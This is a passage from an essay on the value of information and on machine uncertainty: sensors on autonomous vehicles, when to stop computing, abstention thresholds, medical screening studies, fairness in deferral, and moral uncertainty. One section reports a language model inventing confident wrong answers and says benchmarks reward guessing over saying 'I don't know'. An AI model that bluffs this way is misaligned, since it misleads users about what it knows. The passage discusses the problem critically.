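Inputs that are worthless separately can also be valuable together, so a maker that tests each one separately may reject a useful pair. Suppose the maker adds an ultrasound sensor with the same error rates as the radar, and that, whether or not the way is clear, an error by one sensor doesn't change the probability of an error by the other. The probability that the way is clear and both sensors report "clear" is 0.9 × 0.95² ≈ 0.812. The probability that the way isn't clear and both still report "clear" is 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. When both report "clear",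 the vehicle can therefore be about 98.9% sure that the way is clear, which is enough to proceed. The pair is worth 0.812 − 0.009 × 50, or about 0.36.

The gains and losses in these totals fall on different people. Without the thermal camera, the vehicle brakes for every unclear object and never hits anyone. With it, the passengers avoid 855 needless stops for every 1,000 objects, but the vehicle hits one person. The passengers get the whole benefit of the extra certainty, while people on the road are slightly less safe. If the vehicle had already been confident enough to proceed without checking, a sensor would instead have protected pedestrians but caused some needless stops. A maker that advertises a sensor as a safety feature should therefore have to say what its vehicle would do without it.

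The grandmother case looks much less difficult once we calculate what the information is worth. The values used earlier were 3 for sparing a grandmother, 2 for a child and 1 for any other adult, with one adult in five a grandmother. A vehicle that can't tell adults apart spares the child, for a value of 2. One that always recognises grandmothers averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The database therefore adds an average of 0.2 whenever a vehicle must hit either a child or an adult. Lundgren agrees with critics that such unavoidable crashes are rare. If one happens in every 100 million trips, the gain per trip is two billionths on this scale, but the vehicle would scan faces on every trip.

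### When looking does harm

There is a general reason why the calculation never gave a sensor a negative value. In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. If you are betting on a horse, you can calculate its chances from the fact that a champion will ride it, or from that and everything else you know. Ayer asked why you should bet on the second figure if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a 1967 note. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931 (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

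Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before choosing. If the vehicle ignores the thermal camera, it must act the same way after both reports. Proceeding contributes 0.805 in the cases where the camera reports "clear" and −4.905 in the others, a total of −4.1, while braking contributes 0 in both. If the vehicle uses the camera, it can proceed after "clear" and brake otherwise, for a total of 0.805. Choosing the best act for each report can't give a lower total than choosing one act for all of them. The totals are equal when the same act is best for every report, as with the radar.

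This result is about expectations, so a particular observation can still mislead. It also requires the observation to have no costs. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, include money, time and lost opportunities among these costs, and add that observing must not affect any event on which the choice depends. A vehicle that edges forward to see round a parked van violates this last condition if it moves into a cyclist's path. According to Wheeler, Bayesians, who treat learning as revising probabilities by Bayes' rule, usually think that every apparent exception involves some hidden cost of learning.

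Ahmed and Salow think there are real exceptions to the rule that you should look when looking is free. Imagine a clock with a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, which you can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even, although it is odd. At every position, you become two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. Suppose a bet on even or on odd costs 60 cents and returns $1 if it wins. Before looking, you would refuse both bets, since each returns 50 cents on average. After looking, you would buy the one that is sure to lose, so you should not look.

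The example works only if you don't know exactly what you have learned. If you knew that your evidence was "52 to 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers deny that evidence can be hidden in this way. Even if they are wrong, a computer can store the exact reading of its sensor, and its designers can test how often each reading occurs in each position, so the example is less of a problem for a machine than for a person.

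Probability intervals are a more serious problem for Good's result. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible existing rules for such agents. For example, a vehicle using the worst-case rule would give up value to avoid seeing the roadside signal with unknown wiring.

On the road, information is most likely to do harm when a maker is wrong about how reliable its sensor is. Suppose a maker believes that its radar wrongly reports "clear" for 1% of people, when the true figure is 30%. The vehicle will proceed whenever the radar reports "clear", for an average value of 0.855 − 0.03 × 50 = −0.645 per object. Without radar, it would have braked every time, for a value of 0. At a loss of 50, acting on "clear" reports is better than always braking only if the radar misses fewer than about 17% of people. Good's result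 assumes that the agent's probabilities are the right ones for judging the observation, and a maker that hasn't tested its sensor cannot assume this.

The result also doesn't cover what other people do with the information. A database of faces might improve every decision the vehicle makes and still harm the people whose faces it contains.

### Time to think

Each new input also takes time to process. At 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour, the vehicle travels 1.5 metres in every tenth of a second it spends computing. If it needs 15 metres to stop and the unclear object is 18 metres away, it has 3 metres to spare, which gives it a fifth of a second to compute before it must brake.

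Engineers could give the vehicle a quick program or a slow one. The quick program takes a tenth of a second and reports "clear" for 80% of clear roads and 1 in 1,000 occupied ones. The slow program combines more inputs, never makes a mistake and takes three tenths of a second. If a person is there, the vehicle with the slow program will detect them after 4.5 metres, brake with 13.5 metres left and hit them at about 17 kilometres an hour. Suppose that collision counts as a loss of 50, and one at full speed as a loss of 1,000. With the probability of a clear road still at 0.9, the slow program is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, and the quick one 0.72 − 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.62. If the object is 40 metres away, the slow program finishes in time for the vehicle to stop, so it is worth 0.9 and is the better choice.

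Lundgren makes the same point without numbers. For some time limits, a machine with many inputs will reach the wrong decision when one with fewer inputs would have reached the right one. He argues that this holds both for an absolute duty, because the machine may not finish estimating the chance of breaching it, and for a theory that compares consequences. He adds that the extra inputs may be unnecessary at 18 metres but essential in another situation, and the designers have to choose the inputs before they know which situation the machine will meet.

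His argument assumes that the machine must process everything before it acts, which isn't always true. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* stresses that autonomous vehicles make a sequence of decisions in changing surroundings, unlike the single choice in a trolley case. A vehicle can use several processors at once, or brake lightly while it analyses the image and release the brakes if the way is clear, so having more inputs need not slow its first response. It still needs some way to decide when it has analysed enough.

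Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule in 1991 for when a machine should stop computing and act. They treated each computation as an act with a cost and a benefit. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The machine keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, then takes the act that looks best.

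Suppose each tenth of a second that the slow-moving vehicle with the thermal camera spends computing subtracts 0.1 from the value of the analysis. If analysing the thermal image takes a tenth of a second, its net value is 0.805 − 0.1 = 0.705, so the vehicle should do it. Further analysis can add at most 0.095, which is less than the 0.1 that another tenth of a second would subtract, so the vehicle should then act, even though it could still become more certain.

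The words "continuing in the best way" matter in cases like the radar and the ultrasound sensor. Analysing the radar data alone changes nothing, so a program that looked only one step ahead would never start. Analysing both is worth about 0.36 before costs, and the first analysis counts as valuable because it makes the second one useful.

In practice, the penalty for each extra moment of thinking is rarely constant. At 18 metres the first fifth of a second adds almost no risk, but the next tenth could injure someone. Working out the value of a computation also takes time, so designers may have to do much of it in advance, for example by fixing how long the vehicle may think at each speed and distance. Lundgren doubts that this can be treated purely as an optimisation problem, since it requires knowing beforehand how time and accuracy trade off in every situation. He adds that choosing how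 much uncertainty to accept for a quicker decision is partly a moral choice. The calculation supports this second point, because the penalty for thinking too long depends on L.

Time also matters before a vehicle goes on sale. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that low tolerance for accidents may delay driverless systems that would substantially reduce risks. If human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region and a driverless fleet would kill 60, another year of testing would mean 40 more deaths. If the testing cut the fleet's yearly deaths to 55, it would take eight years to make up for the delay, and longer if the maker could have learned the same things from vehicles already in use.

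### Whether there is a duty to find out

On the account so far, certainty is valuable only to the extent that it changes the decision. This may seem too permissive, because people often think that we have a duty to inform ourselves before we act. *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* (Pongiglione, 2021) gives the example of a driver who should make sure that nobody is standing behind the car before reversing into a parking space. Pongiglione thinks such duties derive from other moral duties, in this case the duty not to harm people.

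Calculating the value of information leads to the same conclusion. If the driver is already 99.5% sure that nobody is there and the loss from hitting someone is 50, reversing without looking is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 50 = 0.745. A glance that would reveal anyone there raises this to 0.995, a gain of 0.25. That is far more than the value of the second it takes, and all of it goes to the people who might be behind the car. The driver who didn't look acted wrongly even if the space was empty, because when she decided, looking might have changed what she did.

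Holly Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that "subjective" deontological theories, which tie duties to the agent's own beliefs, cannot properly require people to gather information. On such a theory, your duty is to do what you *believe* is keeping your promise or refraining from killing. A vehicle programmed never to drive into what it believes to be a person would follow this rule perfectly without cameras, because it would never believe a person was in its path.

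Swenson's (2016) main example in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* is Claire, who has to lay off an employee. Justice is best served if she lays off the one she believes to be least productive, but if she doesn't know who that is, she should lay off Max, the most recent recruit. She will have the first duty if she investigates and the second if she doesn't. She will carry out whichever duty she has, so why should she investigate?

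One could answer that the duty Claire would acquire by investigating is weightier. Smith replies with the example of Devon, who can promise to look after Kate's cat or Fred's goldfish, though each friend can easily find somebody else. The promise about the cat would be weightier, since breaking it would be worse, but this gives Devon no reason to choose the cat. Smith concludes that breaking a duty of this kind has negative value but fulfilling it has no positive value. If the same is true of Claire's duty, she gains nothing by investigating.

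Swenson thinks the two cases differ because it would be regrettable if Claire laid off Max without finding out who was least productive, whereas nothing is regrettable about looking after a goldfish. He explains this difference by giving each duty an ideal and a set of second-best substitutes. Claire reaches the ideal of just layoffs only if she investigates, but Devon meets the ideal for promises by keeping whatever promises he makes. This account handles both examples. But Swenson identifies the ideals partly from our judgements about what is regrettable, and he treats a duty to investigate as evidence about how to assign the values. His method can therefore make a theory agree with a duty we already recognise, but it gives a vehicle's designers little help in deciding whether to fit a radar.

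Lee-Stronach (2020), in *The Problem of Ignorance*, argues that deontologists can use decision theory to evaluate the moral importance of information, and that this approach compares favourably with Swenson's. If a duty has a weight, we can ask how likely an observation is to prevent a breach, as with the glance behind the car. So someone who rejects utilitarianism can still explain why the designers should have fitted a camera.

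A general duty to be informed is hard to state. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs seems to be poor advice, while a duty to reflect to some reasonable degree is too vague to help. Hartford argues in *How Much Should a Person Know?* that almost any morally relevant ignorance can look culpable on its own, because so much information is now available, but that a duty to remedy all of it would demand too much. A duty weak enough to be bearable overall would demand too little in individual cases.

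After any fatal crash, it will be easy to name a sensor that would have prevented the death, and its price will look trivial next to a life. Yet no manufacturer could fit every sensor that might save someone. Calculating the value of information helps because it compares whole sets of sensors before anyone knows who will be hurt. A victim's family can still object that the missing sensor cost only $50.

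The calculation also has to use the right values. *You Oughta Know* discusses strategic ignorance, in which people avoid knowledge because it would be enough to move them to do what morality requires. A company might decline to test how well its vehicles detect wheelchair users because a bad result would force an expensive recall. The test may well have a negative value for the company, but the expense of a recall it ought to carry out should not count as a reason against testing. If the calculation includes the people the vehicles might hit, the test has a high value.

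Some information seems worth having even though it can't change the decision at hand. A recording of what the radar registered might not have changed whether the vehicle braked, but it can help investigators learn why the vehicle hit someone and help engineers improve the next version. This fits the view that the value of certainty depends on the decisions it changes, as long as we include later ones. A doctor might also owe it to a patient to listen even when nothing she could say would change her treatment. That seems to be a matter of respect, and it would not justify collecting more data about her to make the doctor more certain.

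### Five steps for judging a design

Lundgren turns the input-selection problem into a procedure for evaluating machines:

1. Establish the basic goals of the machine's decisions.
2. Find out what technical options exist for achieving them.
3. Identify the ethical costs of each option, such as lost privacy or transparency.
4. Weigh the value of accurate and robust decisions against those costs, and look for alternatives that cost less.
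5. For decisions under time pressure, reconsider all of this in light of the risks of deciding too late.

He allows for moving back and forth between the steps, and thinks the fifth may be part of the third and fourth. In 2021 he complained that ethical analysis of machine decisions dealt only with the first step. Since nobody can examine every possible machine, he suggests evaluating a representative sample, shortlisting the designs whose benefits seem to outweigh their risks, and then comparing those.

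For the slow-moving vehicle, the goal might be to avoid hitting people without stopping for every plastic bag. The options could include an ordinary camera, used alone or with a thermal camera, the radar and ultrasound pair, or face recognition. Face recognition fails at the fourth step because a database of names doesn't help determine whether the object is a person. The thermal camera is better than the pair for everyone on or near the road. For every 1,000 unclear objects, it prevents 855 needless stops for the passengers and leads to one collision, while the pair prevents about 812 and leads to nine. The thermal camera's only disadvantages are its price, its processing time and whatever its images reveal.

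The vehicle with only the ordinary camera is harder to compare, because it hits nobody but stops unnecessarily 900 times in 1,000. At a loss of 50, the thermal camera is clearly worth adding, but a pedestrian who never rides in such vehicles could reasonably prefer the one that always stops. Under Lundgren's steps, the makers must weigh certainty against its drawbacks, but the steps do not settle how much the pedestrian's safety may count against the passengers' time.

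## When a machine should decline to decide

If a better sensor costs too much, or would record too much about passers-by, a machine's makers can have it act only when its probability is high enough. Otherwise it abstains, either by declining to decide or by handing the decision to a person. This works only if the machine reports how uncertain it is. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that medical software "will never say that it doesn't know."

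### A score for "I don't know"

Language models often have the same fault, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame it partly on how developers test them. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

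They propose that the question itself should state a confidence target, t, and that the scoring should follow from it:

- A right answer earns 1.
- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t).
- "I don't know" earns 0.

If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

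so answering pays only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4 at t = 0.8 and 99 at t = 0.99. This is the vehicle's threshold again, with the penalty in place of L and "I don't know" in place of braking.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and an 85% chance on each of another 40. At t = 0.8, it should answer them all, for an expected score of 55. At t = 0.9, where the penalty is 9, it should answer only the first 60, for an expected score of 30, because answering the other 40 would lower its score by 20 points. At t = 0.99, it should answer none, since answering all 100 would give it an expected score of −800.

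Ideally the penalty would match the harm that a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm differs between problems, applications and users. Stating t avoids this problem, and a single model may then be the best at every target. They call a model's ability to answer only when its confidence is above the stated target "behavioral calibration". An auditor can check it by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model for a probability. Training a model to do this is hard. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method failed to make models behave differently at different targets, and that its own new method succeeds.

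The scoring rule doesn't help when a model's stated confidence is inaccurate. In the study of financial documents described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 82.9% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90% or more. At t = 0.9, those answers would have scored an average of 0.829 − 0.171 × 9, or about −0.7, even though the model's stated confidence met the threshold for answering. The rule also gives every error the same penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a wrong birthday counts the same as a wrong drug dose.

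### What abstaining costs

The idea of letting a machine abstain goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. In its usual form, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for abstaining. If the best guess has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should abstain when p is 1 − c or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2. The program answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between, so it gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96.

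Chow's rule and the rule for language models are the same, with c = 1 − t. At t = 0.8, a wrong answer scores 5 points less than a right one and "I don't know" scores 1 point less, so abstaining loses a fifth as much as a wrong answer, and c is 0.2. With two classes and c at 0.5 or more, a machine should never abstain, because the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly wrong, and that later researchers proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

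In the vehicle example, braking was a free way to abstain. Now suppose that abstaining costs d whether or not a person is there, perhaps because the vehicle would have to stop on a fast road. Proceeding is better when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L > −d

which gives

p > (L − d)/(L + 1)

With L = 50 and d = 5, the bar is 45/51, or about 0.882, compared with 0.980 when d = 0. At p = 0.9, proceeding has an expected value of −4.1 and abstaining −5, so the vehicle should proceed despite the expected loss. With d = 25, the bar falls to 0.49, and the vehicle should drive towards an object even if it is slightly more likely than not to be a person. Only a serious danger to other people could justify such a high d, and a maker who sets it high to spare passengers a delay is choosing to hit more pedestrians.

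Some decisions have no neutral option. For example, suppose a program advises on antibiotics for a patient who may have pneumonia. Treating a healthy patient counts as a loss of 1, and failing to treat a sick one counts as a loss of 9. If q is the probability of pneumonia, treating has an expected loss of 1 − q and not treating has an expected loss of 9q. If a specialist would always get the answer right but the delay adds a loss of 0.5, the program should refer the patient when q is between about 0.056 and 0.5. If the patient is deteriorating and the delay adds a loss of 1, the program should never refer, because choosing the better option at once has an expected loss of at most 0.9, at q = 0.1. It should then recommend treatment whenever q is above 0.1, however unsure it is.

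A vehicle at speed is in a similar position. If a passenger needs two seconds to look up and take the controls, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second covers 30 metres first, so handing over control is no use when the object is 18 metres away. But the maker can often design the vehicle to abstain earlier, by slowing down before a bend or by not starting a journey in thick fog, when staying parked still does little harm. So a vehicle may have no neutral option on the road because of an earlier decision to drive there at that speed.

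Extra certainty is also less valuable when a machine can abstain at little loss. At p = 0.9 and L = 50, a flawless sensor was worth 0.9 per object to a slow-moving vehicle that would otherwise brake. If a remote operator can always identify the object and each call incurs a loss of 0.3, calling her is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the sensor adds only 0.3. A machine that can only narrow a probability to between 0.8 and 1 might then be almost as good as one that can narrow it to between 0.99 and 1, provided the operator does better than the machine.

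### What people do with the cases they receive

Some of the largest studies of machines that decline to decide come from breast screening, partly because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and are short of radiologists. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past examinations. A program gave each one a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability was. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The program's uncertainty was low enough for it to decide 38% of examinations alone, and two radiologists would have read the rest. This combination would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when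 two radiologists read every examination.

These are good results for a design that removes over a third of the radiologists' reading, but no cases were actually handed over. The researchers combined the program's output with decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, which assumes the radiologists would have decided the same way had they known the program was uncertain. The program would also have missed one 52-year-old woman's cancer, even though it classed its prediction as certain.

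Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a program in daily use at 12 German sites, with 119 radiologists and 461,818 women. The program tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and left the uncertain ones to the radiologists. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in an examination that the program rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. But the radiologists chose whether to use the program for each examination, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Radiologists still read the examinations tagged as normal, so the study does not directly test letting the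 program decide those alone.

In a 2026 trial summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists did not read examinations that a program rated low-risk. Their workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial did not show that the recall rate was acceptably close to the usual one. In Chow's terms, the program reduced the burden of abstaining, but more women were called back for further tests.

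In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave as they normally would when a machine abstains. They gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Each clinician worked through three cases without help and then six with a program that assessed each cause separately. One group saw all the program's predictions. For the other group, the program withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the program chose when to abstain much better than any real program could.

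On the conditions where the program abstained or would have been wrong, the results were:

| | No program | Wrong prediction shown | Program abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining was better overall than showing a wrong prediction, but all the benefit went to patients who did not need the treatment. Patients who did need it were as likely to go without it as when the program was wrong. Clinicians seem to have taken the program's silence about a disease as a hint that the patient did not have it, although they had all ticked a box confirming that silence did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the causes the program did display came to mind more easily. Missed treatments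 rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians, so training may not fully solve the problem. The study was also an online survey, so no patients were at risk.

When a machine does give an answer, people may rely on it too much. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new program. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

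Other doctors rely on machines too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists changed a wrong answer to follow correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases. The German radiologists were in between. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in examinations the program had tagged as normal. A hand-over rule that works for one group of doctors may fail with another, so the maker has to test it with the people who will use it.

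There is only weak evidence that people rely on a machine more sensibly when it displays its uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people struggle to interpret such information and sometimes decide worse because of it. The paper also discusses a Wisconsin court that allowed judges to use COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, as long as written warnings accompanied its scores. The warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, since a judge has little means of evaluating the program and the score still influences her once she has seen it. In the Dutch mammography study, by contrast, the uncertainty estimate determined who read the examination, and nobody had to interpret it. That seems a safer use of the estimate, at least until there is better evidence about how to display uncertainty.

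A person can also hand uncertain cases to a machine. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four junior radiologists in Iran, letting a program settle the mammograms they marked as uncertain. Performance improved in this and every other arrangement that used the program. But the study excluded cases that experts had originally classed as "probably benign", which are likely to include many of the most uncertain ones.

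### Who ends up with the uncertain decisions

A program is usually least certain about the kinds of people it has little data on, so it may abstain mostly in their cases. Sargeant and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a program to assess loan applications. Applicants from under-represented groups often have thinner credit records, so the program sends more of them to a loan officer. They wait longer, and the result depends more on which officer they get. Two applicants equally likely to repay can therefore face different procedures because one belongs to a group the program has less data on.

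The natural reply is that these applicants would be worse off if the program decided their cases on a poor estimate. Often they would be, but abstention does not always make the remaining decisions more accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) warns that it can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a program judges 100 people from each of two groups:

| | Right before abstaining | Abstains on | Right among the rest |
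|---|---|---|---|
| Well-represented group | 90 of 100 | 10 right, 8 wrong | 80 of 82 (98%) |
| Under-represented group | 80 of 100 | 40 right, 5 wrong | 40 of 55 (73%) |

The program's confidence predicts its errors well in the well-represented group and poorly in the other. Abstaining raises accuracy for the first group and lowers it for the second, even though the average over both improves. The program's confidence is poorly calibrated within the second group, and the maker has to correct this before abstention can protect anyone in that group.

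Even with accurate probabilities, a machine may abstain more often for one group than another. Its maker could equalise the rates by requiring less certainty for the group with less data, but that group would then suffer more errors. Whether the difference is unfair seems to depend mainly on what happens to people after the machine abstains. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, but two radiologists would then have read their scans, as in ordinary care, so it is hard to see what the women could complain about. A loan applicant who waits three weeks for a hurried officer has a much better complaint, which the bank could address by hiring more officers or collecting better data.

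Sargeant and colleagues prefer a different design, in which the program always shows its prediction and adds a yellow flag when it is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same procedure, and the officer loses no information. They argue that this is easier to defend under British discrimination law, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions. An officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse. They cite a study by Angelova and colleagues, which found that when lenders overruled a program, most of their decisions were either no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. If officers are as easily influenced as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, a wrong prediction may do harm even when flagged.

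The same findings raise doubts about whether a program should hand its uncertain cases to a person at all, because those cases are often difficult for people too. Neither the loan officer nor the program can observe whether the applicant will repay, because it hasn't happened yet. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet, doctors who wrongly changed their minds on the program's advice tended to be unsure themselves, and the program's assessments of those cases were often unstable. If a program's decisions on its uncertain cases have an average loss of 0.4 and a doctor's have an average loss of 0.6, handing those cases to the doctor increases the average loss, even if the doctor's time is free.

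Declining to decide may still suit the maker, because whoever makes the decision tends to be blamed for it. Suppose the vehicle is 97% sure that the way is clear, L is 50, and braking is no longer safe. Proceeding is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 50 = −0.53. Handing control to a startled passenger is worth −2 on average, because she has no time to look properly, so the vehicle should proceed. But if the maker pays for collisions that the vehicle causes and the passenger is held responsible for those that happen after she takes over, the maker does better by handing over. After the Tempe crash, investigators blamed the operator's inattention, but the system determined that Herzberg was in the vehicle's path too late for a warning then to have given even an attentive operator more than a moment to react.

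Defenders of human control can argue that people offer more than accuracy. A doctor can ask what the patient wants, order another test, notice something the program has no input for, and explain the decision afterwards. These are good reasons to hand a decision to someone with the time and authority to do such things. They do not apply to a passenger who has two seconds to react, or to an officer who has to clear 80 files a day and has only the data the program had. In those cases the machine's maker has still made the decision, by choosing when the machine abstains and who receives the case, and should answer for the resulting errors.

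## Uncertainty about morality itself

A machine that hands a hard case to a person relies on that person to find a better answer, but for some decisions nobody can be sure what is right, even with all the facts. This is called moral uncertainty. Suppose the vehicle correctly identifies the object on the road as a hedgehog, and it is certain that proceeding will kill the animal and that braking will delay the passengers by a few seconds and harm nobody. The vehicle's makers may still not know whether an animal's life matters more than a short delay to people, and no further sensor would settle that question.

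Some philosophers think that moral uncertainty doesn't affect what anyone ought to do, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism. Elizabeth Harman argues that if our duties depended on our moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does. Brian Weatherson thinks that people who hedge between moral theories care too much about doing right, whatever that turns out to be, and too little about things that matter, such as animals and people. Both may be correct about how to judge a person. But the vehicle's makers still have to give it some instruction about hedgehogs, and telling them to follow the true morality doesn't help if they don't know what it is.

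### One theory, or all of them weighed

The simplest instruction is to follow the moral theory one finds most probable, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, if the makers are 90% confident that animals do not matter morally and 10% confident that they do, the vehicle should drive on. The rule doesn't require anyone to compare how much is at stake under different theories, so the vehicle would still drive on if the makers were 49% confident that killing the hedgehog was a terrible wrong.

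The rule also depends on how we count theories. Suppose the makers are 40% confident that animals do not matter and 60% confident that they do, but the 60% is split equally between three theories that differ about how much animals matter. Each of these has only 20%, so the favourite theory is that animals do not matter, although the makers think it more likely that animals do. Johan Gustafsson defended the rule in 2014 but gave it up in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that, according to every theory the person takes seriously, is worse in expectation than an available alternative.

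Choosing the act most likely to be right would solve the problem of counting theories, since there is a 60% chance that the vehicle ought to brake. But it would ignore how bad each mistake would be. Jill's case showed why this matters under factual uncertainty, because the drug she should prescribe has no chance of being the best one.

Many philosophers therefore treat moral theories like possible states of the world. On their view, people should maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports it. We multiply each theory's value for the act by the probability that the theory is correct, and add up the results. Suppose the theory that animals do not matter gives proceeding a value of +1, and its rival gives it −20:

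| | Animals do not matter (0.9) | Animals matter (0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +1 | −20 | −1.1 |
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vehicle should brake, even though its makers are 90% sure that proceeding is right. With a loss of 20, the earlier threshold L/(L + 1) is 20/21, so the makers would have to be more than about 95.2% sure that animals do not matter before the vehicle could proceed.

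Luca Zanetti, a philosopher of science, gives an example that works like Jill's. Under one moral theory, options A, B and C have values of 100, 80 and 0. Under another, equally probable theory, they are 0, 80 and 100. B has an expected value of 80, while A and C each have 50, so we should choose B, even though it isn't the best option under either theory.

The same method applies to L, since people who disagree about how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one death are partly disagreeing about morality. If the makers think 50 and 1,000 are equally likely to be the correct value, the average loss is 525 and the threshold for driving past an unclear object is 525/526, or about 0.998. This is much closer to the threshold for 1,000 than to the threshold for 50, because the theory with more at stake has more influence on the average.

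### Theories without a common scale

Within a single theory, we can ask how many short delays are as bad as a hedgehog's death. But the +1 and the −20 come from different theories, and adding them makes sense only if both use the same unit. The two theories about animals might share one, because they can give the passengers' delay the same weight and differ only on whether the hedgehog's death matters too. Many theories have no such value in common. A utilitarian theory might count deaths, for example, while a Kantian one classifies acts as permitted or forbidden without assigning quantities.

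Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range between the best and worst options in each decision. In the hedgehog example, proceeding would then be worth +1 on one theory and −1 on the other, for a total of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the vehicle should proceed. With only two options, this method always gives the same result as following the more probable theory.

Adding a third option can reverse the result, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the vehicle could also swerve into a ditch, which both theories value at −100. The ranges are then 101 for the first theory and 100 for the second. After rescaling, proceeding is better than braking by 1/101 on the first theory and worse by 20/100 on the second. Weighted by the theories' probabilities, these differences are about +0.009 and −0.02, so the vehicle should brake. It is hard to believe that whether the vehicle should brake for a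 hedgehog could depend on the presence of a ditch. Others have proposed equalising how widely each theory's values vary across all possible options, but there are infinitely many options and no obvious way to decide how much each should count.

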